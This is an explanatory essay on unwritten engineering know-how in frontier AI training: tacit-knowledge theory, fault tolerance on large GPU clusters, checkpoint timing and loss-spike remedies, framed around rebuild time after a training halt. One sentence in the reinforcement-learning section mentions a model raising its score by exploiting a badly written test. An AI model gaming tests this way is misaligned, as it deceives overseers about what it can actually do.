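# Unwritten engineering knowledge in frontier AI training and how quickly it is lost

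## What tacit knowledge is, and where it enters the training of a model

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in a task but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. Codified knowledge is recorded in papers, code, logs or manuals that another team can use. Companies train large AI models by passing trillions of words and word fragments through a network of adjustable numbers, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. They publish some of what they learn in papers and release some of the software, but much of the rest is in their engineers' memories and habits.

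Frontier training means training models at or near the highest capability of the day, on thousands of chips or more. Suppose a lab stops this work and trains nothing large for two years. It keeps its papers and code, but some of its engineers leave and the rest work on other things. What has it lost by the time it starts again? Two terms help frame this as a question that evidence could answer. Knowledge depreciation is the rate at which past experience becomes less useful when nobody renews it. Rebuild time is how long the lab takes, after restarting work, to match the capability it had before the idle period.

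If one party broke an agreement to halt frontier training, the time it needed to rebuild lost skills would determine how much warning the others got. A lab that could recover in a few weeks would leave the agreement almost entirely dependent on chip controls and inspections, whereas a recovery time of a year or more would add a delay that nobody had to enforce. People who expect a long delay often cite nuclear weapons design, the best-known example of know-how that is said to disappear when practice stops.

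### Knowing without telling

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with skills. A cyclist can keep his balance with no idea, or quite the wrong idea, of how he does it. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular acts without attending to them. If he turns his full attention to those acts, he can no longer ride properly.

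Skills of judgement have the same structure, and they are closer to what an engineer does. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still fail to recognise it in a patient without practice under a teacher. Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill without being able to put all of it into words. Instruction always leaves a gap that the pupil has to bridge by his own effort, and in doing so he discovers what the teacher could not tell him. Polanyi granted that an observer can sometimes identify parts of a skill afterwards, as motion studies do for muscular acts. This helps in training, but the learner still has to find the knack of putting the parts together.

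In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the British sociologist of science Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone put in the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies without being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person picks it up by taking part in that community's life. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers of the book, gives the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable requires collective knowledge. Collins held that people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but that nobody can foresee a way to spell out the collective kind. In practice the three usually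 occur together and feel alike to a learner, who in every case has to spend time with someone who has the knowledge.

### The laser that nobody built from the literature

Collins's evidence goes back to *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study of physicists at seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new carbon dioxide laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in early 1970. It worked at atmospheric pressure, where the electric discharge in earlier gas lasers tended to collapse into an arc. The equipment was modest, costing perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

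Yet Collins met nobody who had got the laser to work from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged people with one. Four of the twelve links he mapped involved someone moving for a longer stay. Twice, respondents told him they had failed to learn from an intermediary who had all the details but had never built the laser himself.

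In an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what was missing. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance (it resists a rapid change of current) for the laser to fire. Someone building from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. A visitor to a working laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode and built one too.

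Contact could also pass on mistakes. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A British laboratory could not overcome the difficulties. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

The study shows that a written record can be useless for building a laser even when good physicists read it carefully, and that a practitioner can often supply the missing piece. It does not show that some knowledge cannot be written down, though people often cite it as proof of that. Once somebody has noticed that the wire matters, a single sentence conveys it, and Collins himself later classed much of the laser builders' knowledge as relational. Some of the gaps were deliberate. Scientists told him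 that they answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins also warned that he had picked a new, experimental field where the effect would be easy to see, and he did not rule out that a laboratory might one day succeed from print.

Tacit knowledge can be slow to pass on, even between willing partners. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Moscow team that had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals. Western laboratories failed to match the result for about 20 years. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week they succeeded. Part of the technique, as the blog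 Nintil recounts from the same paper, was to grease the thread holding the crystal with oil from the experimenter's own skin, and only some people's skin oil worked. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so a single trained person could carry the skill to a new place. For the idle lab, this suggests that the number of experienced people who remain matters at least as much as the number of files.

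Both cases concern bench physics, and the lab should be in a better position because it works with software. A circuit diagram leaves out the length of the wire, whereas a saved training script includes every setting the team typed, even those they never thought worth mentioning. Collins listed this kind of "turnkey" packaging among the ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. But a script depends on the chips and software libraries of its day, which will have changed after two years, and it doesn't preserve the reasons for the team's choices.

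### Secret, unwritten and hard to write

Some know-how is secret, some is unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write it down, and some is hard to put into words. An idle period affects each kind differently, but people often conflate them when they argue about lost know-how.

The data mixture is the set of proportions in which sources such as code, web text and mathematics enter training. Labs commonly keep the details from competitors, but inside the lab the mixture is a short list of numbers in a file, which would survive two years of idleness intact. The lab loses it only by deleting the file, closing down, or cutting off the people who have access, and then it loses all of it at once. A different organisation trying to rebuild would have to work the mixture out afresh, since nobody outside the lab had it. Nintil distinguishes private facts like these from tacit knowledge, because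 anyone could learn them without effort once their owners made them public.

The reason the team rejected some other mixture may exist only in a few people's memories. An engineer could have written it down in five minutes, but didn't because everyone in the room already knew. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long account by Hugging Face, a company that trains and releases open models, criticises published reports for presenting what worked in tidy order and omitting the late-night debugging and the dead ends. This kind of knowledge is lost as people leave or forget. A lab that expects a halt could save much of it by interviewing its staff, if it knew what to ask. Collins identified two obstacles. The expert may not realise that a newcomer needs to be told something, while the newcomer does not know the right question. Or the expert may do something correctly out of habit and never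 have noticed that it matters, in which case no interview will reveal it.

The third example is judging a loss spike. Loss is the measure of prediction error that training lowers, and a loss spike is a sudden rise in it, which may recover or ruin the run. An engineer watching a spike has to judge which is happening. She can list the signs she looks for, but using the list well takes experience of live runs. This skill could fade even in people who stay at the lab, because there are no runs to watch. Better documents would only partly help, though smaller runs might preserve some of the skill. Someone may eventually put it into words, since Collins allows that people could in principle explain individual skills, but that would help a lab that stops training only if someone had done so by the date it stopped.

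Collins suggested an easy remedy for part of this problem. Experimenters should report how hard a result was to get, in months and failed attempts, both at first and now. The same information would help a team returning to an old training recipe tell whether a tenth failure was normal or a sign that something was wrong.

### Where the decisions fall in a training run

Long before training starts, engineers gather text and code, remove duplicates and junk, and cut the rest into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. They also decide how much of each kind of data to use, and intuition is a poor guide to that choice. Hugging Face gives the example that scientific papers can make small models worse, even though they look like ideal material, apparently because the writing is so specialised and narrow in style. Software can apply a quality filter to billions of pages, but somebody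 has to decide what counts as quality and how much to throw away.

Reasoning alone will not settle such choices, so teams run ablations, trial runs that each change one choice to measure its effect. Hugging Face recommends starting from a design that already works, testing one promising change at a time, and adding each change that helps to the design before testing the next. No team can test everything, and the choices interact, so the skill lies in picking which trials to run. To predict whether a gain in a small model will survive in a large one, labs train a series of models of increasing size, called a scaling ladder, and extend the trend to full scale. Hugging Face reports that promising small-scale results sometimes failed to carry over. Someone eventually has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to commit the main budget.

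Pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, uses that budget. The model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens, and its loss falls as it improves. At regular intervals the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and training state from which the run can resume. Engineers track how well the machinery is working with two figures, goodput and model FLOP utilisation (MFU). Goodput is the ideal duration of a run divided by its actual duration, so every breakdown lowers it. MFU is the share of the chips' rated arithmetic speed that a run turns into useful training computation. When something looks wrong, the team must choose between carrying on, going back to a checkpoint and starting over. Hugging Face restarted the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion adjustable numbers, after 1 trillion tokens of a run that eventually covered 11 trillion. Restarting discards completed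 work, but continuing risks wasting far more. The team has no formula for making that choice when it doesn't yet know the cause of the problem.

Towards the end of pre-training, many labs add a stage called mid-training. They shift the data mixture towards material they value more, such as mathematics, code or long documents, while making smaller and smaller adjustments to the model. They have to judge when to do this and which trade-offs to accept, since a model that improves at mathematics may get worse at something else.

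In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers or actions, and the training system updates it according to a score. For a programming task, the score might come from running the code against tests. A model can sometimes raise its score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a badly written test. Engineers therefore read samples of its output to judge whether a rising score reflects a better model or a defective scoring rule. They also decide which tasks to include and when to stop training.

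Developers evaluate the model's abilities throughout training and use the results to decide what to do at every other stage. A model may score well because it can do the work or because the test questions were in its training data, and it may score badly because a prompt was poorly worded. Judging whether a model is good enough to release is like the baker judging his loaf, because the standard belongs to a community of developers and users and changes over time.

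A newcomer does not have to make all these decisions from scratch. According to Hugging Face, the Chinese developer Qwen built its first models on the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2, another Chinese model, started from the design of DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face estimates that, with such foundations, two or three people with enough computing power could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. The same guide calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" in which teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than teams that train one every year. Neither statement is a measurement, and SmolLM3 is far smaller than a frontier model. Together, though, they suggest that our idle lab would still have the public recipes for older models when it resumed training, but no recent practice of its own. Its difficulties would probably be worst at the largest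 scale, where the fewest recipes exist and few people have ever worked.

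## Keeping thousands of chips working on one run

In most large training runs, one failed chip can stop thousands of others. The chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processors, which suit this kind of arithmetic), typically eight to a server. A frontier model does not fit in one GPU's memory, so engineers split it across many GPUs and then run several copies of the split model, each reading different text. At every step, each copy calculates gradients, which give the direction in which to change the model's numbers to lower the loss. In synchronous training, the copies pool their gradients over the network and all make the same change before starting the next step. If a GPU fails partway through a step, its part of the gradients never arrives and all the others wait.

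*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model it trained on up to 16,384 GPUs, records 466 interruptions in 54 days of what was then a very large run. Meta had planned 47 of them, and it attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The unexpected interruptions averaged only one per GPU roughly every six years, but with 16,384 GPUs that meant one about every three hours.

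### From a failed chip to the next useful step

A person or program first has to find out which machine failed. A single fault makes every GPU in the run look stuck, and Meta found that when a link between GPUs inside a server broke, operations often stalled without a clear error code. Many teams wait for a time limit to expire and then kill the job, which *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) criticises as a waste of GPU time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster tool that Meta built. Every 5 to 20 seconds, it collects a record of communication from all the GPUs. When a run hangs, it identifies which exchange the whole job is waiting for, and then which GPUs failed to join or finish it. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate failures, in jobs of several hundred GPUs, it identified the right server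 97.8% of the time.

Next, the system swaps the bad server (or "node") for a healthy one. *LLM360 K2* (2025) trained an open model on 60 nodes and kept four more in reserve. At Meta's scale, getting new machines from the company's scheduler could take up to five minutes, and keeping spares ready removed most of that delay. The GPUs then have to reconnect with one another, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, even after Meta had customised the software. After that, they load the last checkpoint. The first training step can then take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one, because the software has to prepare data and compile code again. Finally, the run repeats the steps it had completed since the checkpoint.

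By 2024 Meta had automated most of this routine. During the 54 days of the Llama 3 count, engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Smaller teams have done more by hand. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, describes people resubmitting the job to the queue after every error, although it notes that the scheduler could have done this automatically.

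### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint costs time, but so does repeating work after a failure. Let C be the time a save takes away from training, M the average time between failures, and T the interval between saves. Saving uses up a fraction C/T of the run. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 of work, so repeated work uses up a fraction T/(2M). The total is smallest when the two fractions are equal, which gives Young's formula:

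T = √(2CM)

For Llama 3, the mean time between failures, M, is 54 days divided by 419, or about 186 minutes. If a save took one minute, the best interval between saves would be about 19 minutes. Saving and repeated work would take about 5% each, so the run would lose roughly 10% of its time before counting restarts. Meta reported that more than 90% of its elapsed time went into useful training, which suggests that its saves held up the GPUs for less than a minute. The formula assumes that failures come at random and that a save is short compared with the time between them. At the best interval, the combined loss is √(2C/M), where C is the time a save takes, so cutting C to a quarter halves the loss.

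A team can look up the formula, but it can learn the true value of M only by running its own cluster for a while. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes another figure from Meta, a failure every 7.9 hours in jobs of 1,024 GPUs, which is about six times the Llama 3 rate per GPU. A team that borrowed M from another cluster, even one at the same company, could therefore choose a poor interval.

Saved checkpoints can also be deleted by accident. On the last day of training StarCoder, an earlier model, Hugging Face found that the whole checkpoint folder was gone. Someone had left a delete command at the end of an old test script. The command ran only when a job finished, and none of the earlier restarts had got that far. The team had a copy from the day before, so it lost one day. It now uploads each checkpoint to remote storage before deleting the local copy.

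### When restarting everything takes too long

Stopping the whole run for each failure worked well enough for Meta at about 32,000 GPUs, with 95% to 97% effective training time, but it worked badly at 100,000. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at that size at 18 minutes and recovery at up to 10, which can leave only 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. The larger number of GPUs does not fully explain the failure rate. With eight GPUs per server, the rate on the 32,000-GPU run would imply a failure about every 50 minutes at 100,000.

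Meta solved this by restarting only the part that had failed. It divided the GPUs into 10 to 20 groups, each holding a full copy of the model. If a GPU fails, its group drops out and the others continue with somewhat less data per step. When the group is ready to return, it copies the current state from a healthy group while that group is still working on a step. At the end of the step, the returning group contributes a gradient of zero and receives the same update as the other groups, so its copy of the model then matches theirs. This cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80%.

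The timing comes from a single experiment on 98,000 GPUs, which the team could not afford to repeat. The evidence that the method does not harm the model comes from tests on only 256 GPUs. Few organisations could have collected even this much evidence, and a lab that had never trained on more than 30,000 GPUs would have had little reason to invent the method.

### Faults that leave the run going

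A run can also slow down without stopping. *Mycroft* (2025), a study of communication faults in training clusters, distinguishes "gray failures", in which training halts without triggering an alarm, from faults that only slow it down. In a synchronous run, one slow GPU holds back all the rest. As Hugging Face added nodes in a test before training SmolLM3, the rate at which the nodes could pool data suddenly fell from 350 to 100 gigabytes per second because one GPU had overheated and slowed itself down. Higher midday temperatures also made Llama 3's training throughput vary by 1% to 2% over the day.

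Corrupted arithmetic is more worrying, because a faulty chip can return a wrong number without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Meta blamed it for six of Llama 3's interruptions, and according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while the company was training its Gemini models. On Meta's 32,000-GPU run, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven servers, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring numbers, out of 2 trillion in the model, had suddenly jumped above 10 million. The engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

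Some systems detect corruption only from its effects. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a ByteDance system that looks for a fivefold jump in the loss or the gradients, but by then the bad numbers have already entered training. An engineer looking at a loss spike therefore has to consider broken hardware as well as bad data or poor settings. Experience matters more in diagnosing these faults than in dealing with a dead chip. Meta's automation handled most visible failures well, but numerical faults often needed people to investigate.

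### A run on 8,192 chips in 2026

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on the company's reasoning model, gives an unusually detailed account of lost time. The company pre-trained the underlying model on 8,192 NVIDIA GB200 chips and reached 90.0% goodput. It lost 51 hours, which implies a run of about three weeks. Drops in MFU, when the run continued but more slowly than it should have, accounted for 18 of those hours. The run completed no steps for another 14 hours and spent 6.5 repeating steps after returning to a checkpoint. The company did not break down the remaining 12.5 hours.

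So more compute was lost to slow running than to stoppages. Microsoft AI first reduced crashes, then found the silent slowdowns harder to remove. It attributed the drops in MFU to checkpointing, a degraded network, memory pressure and changes in hardware health. It came to treat a drop in MFU as an incident that needed a response, even when the run had not stopped.

Asynchronous checkpoints reduced the time training stops for each save. The GPUs copy the model's state into the server's ordinary memory and go back to training, while a separate process writes the copy to storage. This shrinks C in Young's formula to little more than the time the first copy takes. Microsoft AI also rewrote parts of the saving software and made it more than ten times faster. For recovery, it used hot standbys, which are spare workers that are already running and can take over without relaunching the job. When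 a job restarted on the GB200s, the GPUs sometimes still had memory allocated to the previous attempt, so the new attempt ran out of memory and crashed. This happened repeatedly until the engineers made the software clear the server's caches at each restart.

The company also made training deterministic, so that two runs with the same hardware, software and settings produce the same model down to the last bit. This takes effort because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the final digits. The engineers fixed the order of the data and of the additions, and saved the state of the random-number generators in every checkpoint. They also switched off a network feature that speeds up the pooling of gradients but does not always add in the same order. Determinism gave them a simple test for hidden faults. After a restart, the run repeats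 steps it has already done, and if the loss doesn't exactly match the earlier record, something is wrong with the machines or the software.

Microsoft AI kept many faults out of the run by testing nodes before using them. Every node had to pass long stress tests alone, then tests with the rest of its rack, and in some cases tests across racks. Repaired nodes had to pass again before returning. The company also excluded several racks with fewer than 16 healthy nodes from large runs.

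Microsoft AI's 90% goodput is hard to compare with Llama 3's similar figure because Microsoft AI subtracted time for slow running, while Meta defined its figure as time spent on useful training divided by elapsed time. Goodput also doesn't show how efficiently the chips ran at normal speed. Microsoft AI's MFU was about 20% and Llama 3's was 38% to 43%, though the chips and model designs differed and Microsoft AI had given up some speed for determinism. Reaching even 20% took repeated work. When the team introduced a new design and doubled the number of chips, MFU fell from 22% to about 16%, and the engineers had to find new bottlenecks before it recovered to 20%.

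### Every cluster has its own faults

Microsoft AI trained in a data centre that its parent company owned and ran. A lab that rents its machines may have far less control. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, Yi Tay describes moving from Google to Reka, a start-up that leased clusters of hundreds to thousands of chips from several providers. He calls the result a "hardware lottery". Quality varied even between clusters from the same provider, and the team could rarely predict what it would get. Some clusters had only annoying problems, while others failed every few hours because of bad cables or GPU errors. Some had file systems so slow that saving a checkpoint timed out, and on others MFU collapsed whenever a colleague began moving large amounts of data. Almost every cluster seemed to need its own fixes. The team ended up building monitoring tools and faster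 checkpointing, and even installed its own file system.

Tay could hardly remember Google's own chips, TPUs, failing. He once accidentally left a job running for a month, and it never crashed. He suspected that the hardware team mainly explained the difference, rather than the chips, and that Google's engineers might have shielded him from hearing about failures. Years of training large models at Google had taught him little about keeping machines running, because other people did that work. If his experience is typical, a lab that keeps its famous researchers through a halt but lets its infrastructure engineers go would lose more knowledge than its list of publications suggests. This is one person's account, though, and Tay was also new to GPUs and their software, so unfamiliarity may have caused some of the trouble.

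Hugging Face was experienced, but when it started training SmolLM3 on 384 GPUs, throughput fell sharply within hours. Nothing similar had happened in the ablations. The shared storage system, which other teams were also filling, had begun moving parts of the 24-terabyte data set to slower remote storage during the run. The engineers copied the data to drives inside each node instead, but a replacement node arrived empty and took an hour and a half to fill, even from a neighbouring node. They solved this by keeping a spare node with the data already on it.

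Throughput still dropped at intervals, and the drops became much sharper. The engineers suspected the hardware until they reproduced the drops on a single node, and then on every other node they tried. The remaining difference from the ablations was the planned length of the run. When they cut it from about 3 million steps to 32,000, the drops shrank. The dataloader, which feeds text to the GPUs, was causing the drops by building an index that grew with the number of steps. In short trials, the index had never been large enough to matter, and the team had not used this dataloader for a large run before. When they switched back to the one they had used for their previous model, throughput recovered.

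### What public software covers

Much of the basic software is now available to anyone. PyTorch, the free software that most labs build on, includes a library for saving checkpoints across many machines and a recorder that helps engineers find out why GPUs have stopped communicating. NVIDIA supplies diagnostic tests that last from a few seconds to two hours, and tests of this kind caught two bad GPUs before Hugging Face started training SmolLM3. Slurm, a common job scheduler, can restart a failed run automatically. Public training frameworks such as Megatron-LM split a model across GPUs. A lab that returned after two idle years would still have all of these tools, and they would probably have improved.

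Teams training at large scale still change much of the software they adopt. Microsoft AI kept only the outer interface and central logic of PyTorch's checkpoint library, and Meta runs its own version of NVIDIA's communication software. ByteDance's engineers report that settings chosen in small tests often perform poorly at full scale, so they have to keep measuring and adjusting during the real run.

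Other knowledge applies only to a particular set of machines at a particular time, such as which nodes are unreliable or how much traffic the storage can handle. Even an experienced company has to keep updating it, as Meta's two published counts show.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs (419 in total) | Later run, about 32,000 GPUs (678 in total) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
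| GPU memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Storage drives | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%), including other numerical faults |

The categories may not match exactly, but the change is large. Salpekar and colleagues credit the fall in GPU faults to earlier work on specific failures and to quick removal of malfunctioning chips. Interruptions per server were also roughly 40% less frequent than in the Llama 3 run. But a bug in the drives' built-in software and faults in PCIe devices had become a serious problem. Meta's experience had helped it handle the old faults but not predict the new ones. A lab restarting on a new cluster will probably see more of both kinds, because untested machines are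 more likely to contain faulty GPUs, as the *Salamandra Technical Report* points out, and a new generation of chips brings unfamiliar failures.

Engineers can learn some of this before the chips arrive. Meta built an emulator that runs the control software for a 100,000-GPU job on ordinary processors, without the real calculations. It showed that the step that determines which groups of GPUs are healthy would take 9 seconds at full scale. The engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the step later took the same time on the real cluster. If the terms of a training halt allowed it, a lab could in principle keep practising this way, though the emulator cannot reproduce an overheated GPU or a chip that makes arithmetic errors.

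## Recognising and repairing unstable training

Training can go wrong even when every chip works. At each step, a program called the optimiser changes the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far it moves them. If it moves them too far, each step can make the model worse, and the loss rises sharply.

A loss with a single parameter x shows how. Suppose the loss is ½kx², a valley with its lowest point at x = 0 and walls that get steeper as k increases. The gradient is kx, so a step with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηk)x. With η = 0.1 and k = 5, x halves at every step. With k = 25, the multiplier is −1.5, so x goes from 1 to −1.5, 2.25 and −3.4, landing higher on the opposite wall each time. The steps diverge once ηk exceeds 2. In a real model the steepness varies from place to place, so a run can cross this threshold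 without any change of settings. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem whether this mechanism causes the spikes in large runs. Engineers do know several places where trouble tends to start.

### Where instability starts

Attention is the part of a language model that works out how much each earlier token matters to the current one. The model computes a list of d numbers called a query for the current token, and a similar list called a key for each earlier token. The score for a pair is

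s = (q · k) / √d

The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token with score s gets a weight of e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the tokens. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 73% and 27%, but scores of 20 and 10 give 99.995% and 0.005%. The softmax is then saturated, meaning that small changes in the scores hardly affect the weights. Almost no gradient passes through it, so training cannot easily correct a bad choice. Scores can grow quickly because each is the product of a query and a key, so doubling both quadruples the score. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, saw the largest scores pass 1,000 in a test model with 53 billion parameters. Scores that high usually cause loss spikes and sometimes ruin the run, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's report on its trillion-parameter model.

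The optimiser can also destabilise training. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter: m, of its recent gradients, and v, of their squares. It moves the parameter by η × m/√v, where η is the learning rate. This keeps the steps a similar size whether gradients are large or small, as long as v is up to date. At each step v becomes β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², where g is the new gradient, so a higher β₂ makes v adapt more slowly. Suppose a gradient has held steady at 1, then jumps to 10 and stays there. With β₂ = 0.999, a common general-purpose setting, v adapts so slowly that after ten steps the parameter is moving almost five times as far per step as before. With β₂ = 0.95 it moves only about 8% further. *COPUS* (2026), a study of batch sizes, describes such a lag when a run switches to larger batches. The learning rate rises at once while v still reflects the old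 gradients, and the loss spikes for a few steps.

At its last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. With exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, but *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding makes such a drift dangerous. Chips save time by using short number formats such as BF16, which rounds values between 256 and 512 to multiples of 2. Logits of 3.1 and 2.6 make the first token 1.6 times as likely as the second. If both drift up by 300, BF16 rounds them to 304 and 302, and the first token becomes 7.4 times as likely as the second.

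The gradients across the vocabulary normally cancel out, but Adam rescales each parameter separately, which upsets this balance and produces the drift. Chen and colleagues trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the amount that makes the best use of the computing power. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly the same loss for most of training, so an engineer watching only the loss would have seen no sign of trouble until most of the budget had been used. Then the run with the higher rate got worse and never recovered. In smaller models, lower precision made this failure happen earlier, while 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer prevented it for as long as the tests ran.

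The fourth weak point is specific to mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest open ones. Some of their layers contain hundreds of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If one expert receives slightly more tokens, it learns faster, which can lead the router to send it even more, while experts that receive few tokens learn little. The busiest experts may then start producing extreme values. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's report on models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, found that loss spikes consistently accompanied these extreme values, which routing seemed to make worse.

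### What the remedies do and what they cost

Gradient clipping is the bluntest remedy. It limits the length of the whole gradient, ‖g‖, to a threshold c:

g ← g × min(1, c/‖g‖)

With a clipping threshold of c = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size. Clipping takes almost no computing time, but it shrinks useful large gradients along with harmful ones, and it does not reduce attention scores or logits that have already grown. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter training run for an open model unrelated to Kimi K2. Clipping took effect on 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second, and the run still had hundreds of loss spikes.

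Query-key normalisation controls attention scores directly by rescaling each query and key before the model compares them. In the form that *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) sets out, each query becomes

q ← q / √(mean(q²) + ε)

where mean(q²) is the average of its squared entries and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Keys get the same treatment. Both lists then have a length of about √d, so no score can exceed √d, or roughly 11 for lists of 128 numbers. Many models then multiply the result by learned factors, which can let the limit creep up. The price is an extra calculation for every query and key, both in training and whenever anyone uses the model. It also didn't suit Kimi K2, whose attention design saves memory by never storing the full keys during use.

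Moonshot therefore invented QK-Clip, which leaves the attention calculation alone and shrinks the parameters behind it. Attention runs many times in parallel, in units called heads. After each optimiser step, the software looks up the largest score S that each head produced. If S is above a threshold τ, it rescales the matrices that generate that head's queries and keys:

γ = τ/S,  W_q ← √γ × W_q,  W_k ← √γ × W_k

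If S is 400 and τ is 100, γ is 0.25, so the method halves both matrices and the score falls to a quarter. The parts of the matrices that encode word position need slightly different treatment in Kimi K2. Only a few heads had exploding scores, so Moonshot clipped only those heads. The method needs little extra computation because the model has already calculated the scores, but it overrides the optimiser's latest update, and somebody has to choose τ.

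*Kimi K2* used τ = 100 for 15.5 trillion tokens. The largest scores rose to this limit, stayed there, and came down by themselves after about 30% of training. The published loss curve, which leaves out the very beginning, shows no spikes. Moonshot did not train a second trillion-parameter model without QK-Clip, so the evidence for it is that curve and the exploding scores in the smaller test.

For drifting logits, Google introduced z-loss while training PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. It adds a penalty to the loss:

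L = L_prediction + λ(log Z)²

Here Z is the sum of e^z over all the logits z, and λ is usually 0.0001. Adding 100 to every logit adds 100 to log Z, so the penalty discourages drift that leaves the prediction loss unchanged. At log Z = 100 the penalty is 1, which is about as large as the prediction loss of some big models late in training. The drawback is that the optimiser no longer minimises prediction loss alone. Chen and colleagues got better stability by using a simpler optimiser for the last layer only, which does not upset the balance between gradients. At the highest learning rate they tried, every version that kept Adam for the last layer failed, including one with z-loss, but their largest models had 1.4 billion parameters.

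Some labs train more slowly to keep training stable. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model with an extra gate in its normalisation layers. The gate slows training by about 5%, which the developers accepted in return for steadier training and better results in low precision.

### Wait, rewind or stop

When the loss jumps, the engineer on call can wait, go back to a checkpoint, lower the learning rate, or stop the run and look for a bug or a broken chip. The early large runs relied heavily on people to make this choice. *COPUS* recounts that PaLM's loss spiked about 20 times, and that Google's engineers returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of text that had triggered it. Meta's public logbook for OPT-175B, a model from the same year, records similar instabilities, after which engineers lowered the learning rate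 and restarted.

The text in a batch can set off a spike in a model that was already vulnerable, so skipping the batch may address only part of the cause. When Chen and colleagues skipped the triggering batches in small models and restored the optimiser's earlier state, new spikes appeared later. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the models then learned less well.

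*K2-Horizon* gives a rare step-by-step record of such decisions. The team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, and every half hour a program checked the recent loss, which was normally about 0.9. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and passed 1.2 at least once, the program restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. A looser test only sent a notification. The team had to choose these thresholds for this run and would have to change them if the normal loss shifted.

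Restarting from the latest checkpoint often worked. In 40 cases the run had to go back further, once by 4,217 steps, which meant repeating about 140 billion tokens of training. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. The program returned to step 199,500, and the loss spiked again in almost the same place. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five failed within the next few steps. The run got through only after going back to step 196,000. New spikes then appeared a few hundred steps later, and the program restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a return to step 200,000 got the run past them.

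The team had deliberately set no limit on such repeats. If training keeps failing from the same checkpoint, an engineer gets an alert and decides how far back to go. The engineer needs to go back far enough to reach a stable model without throwing away more good training than necessary. After restarting from the earlier checkpoint, the model presumably trained on the same text again, which suggests that its internal state mattered as well as the text.

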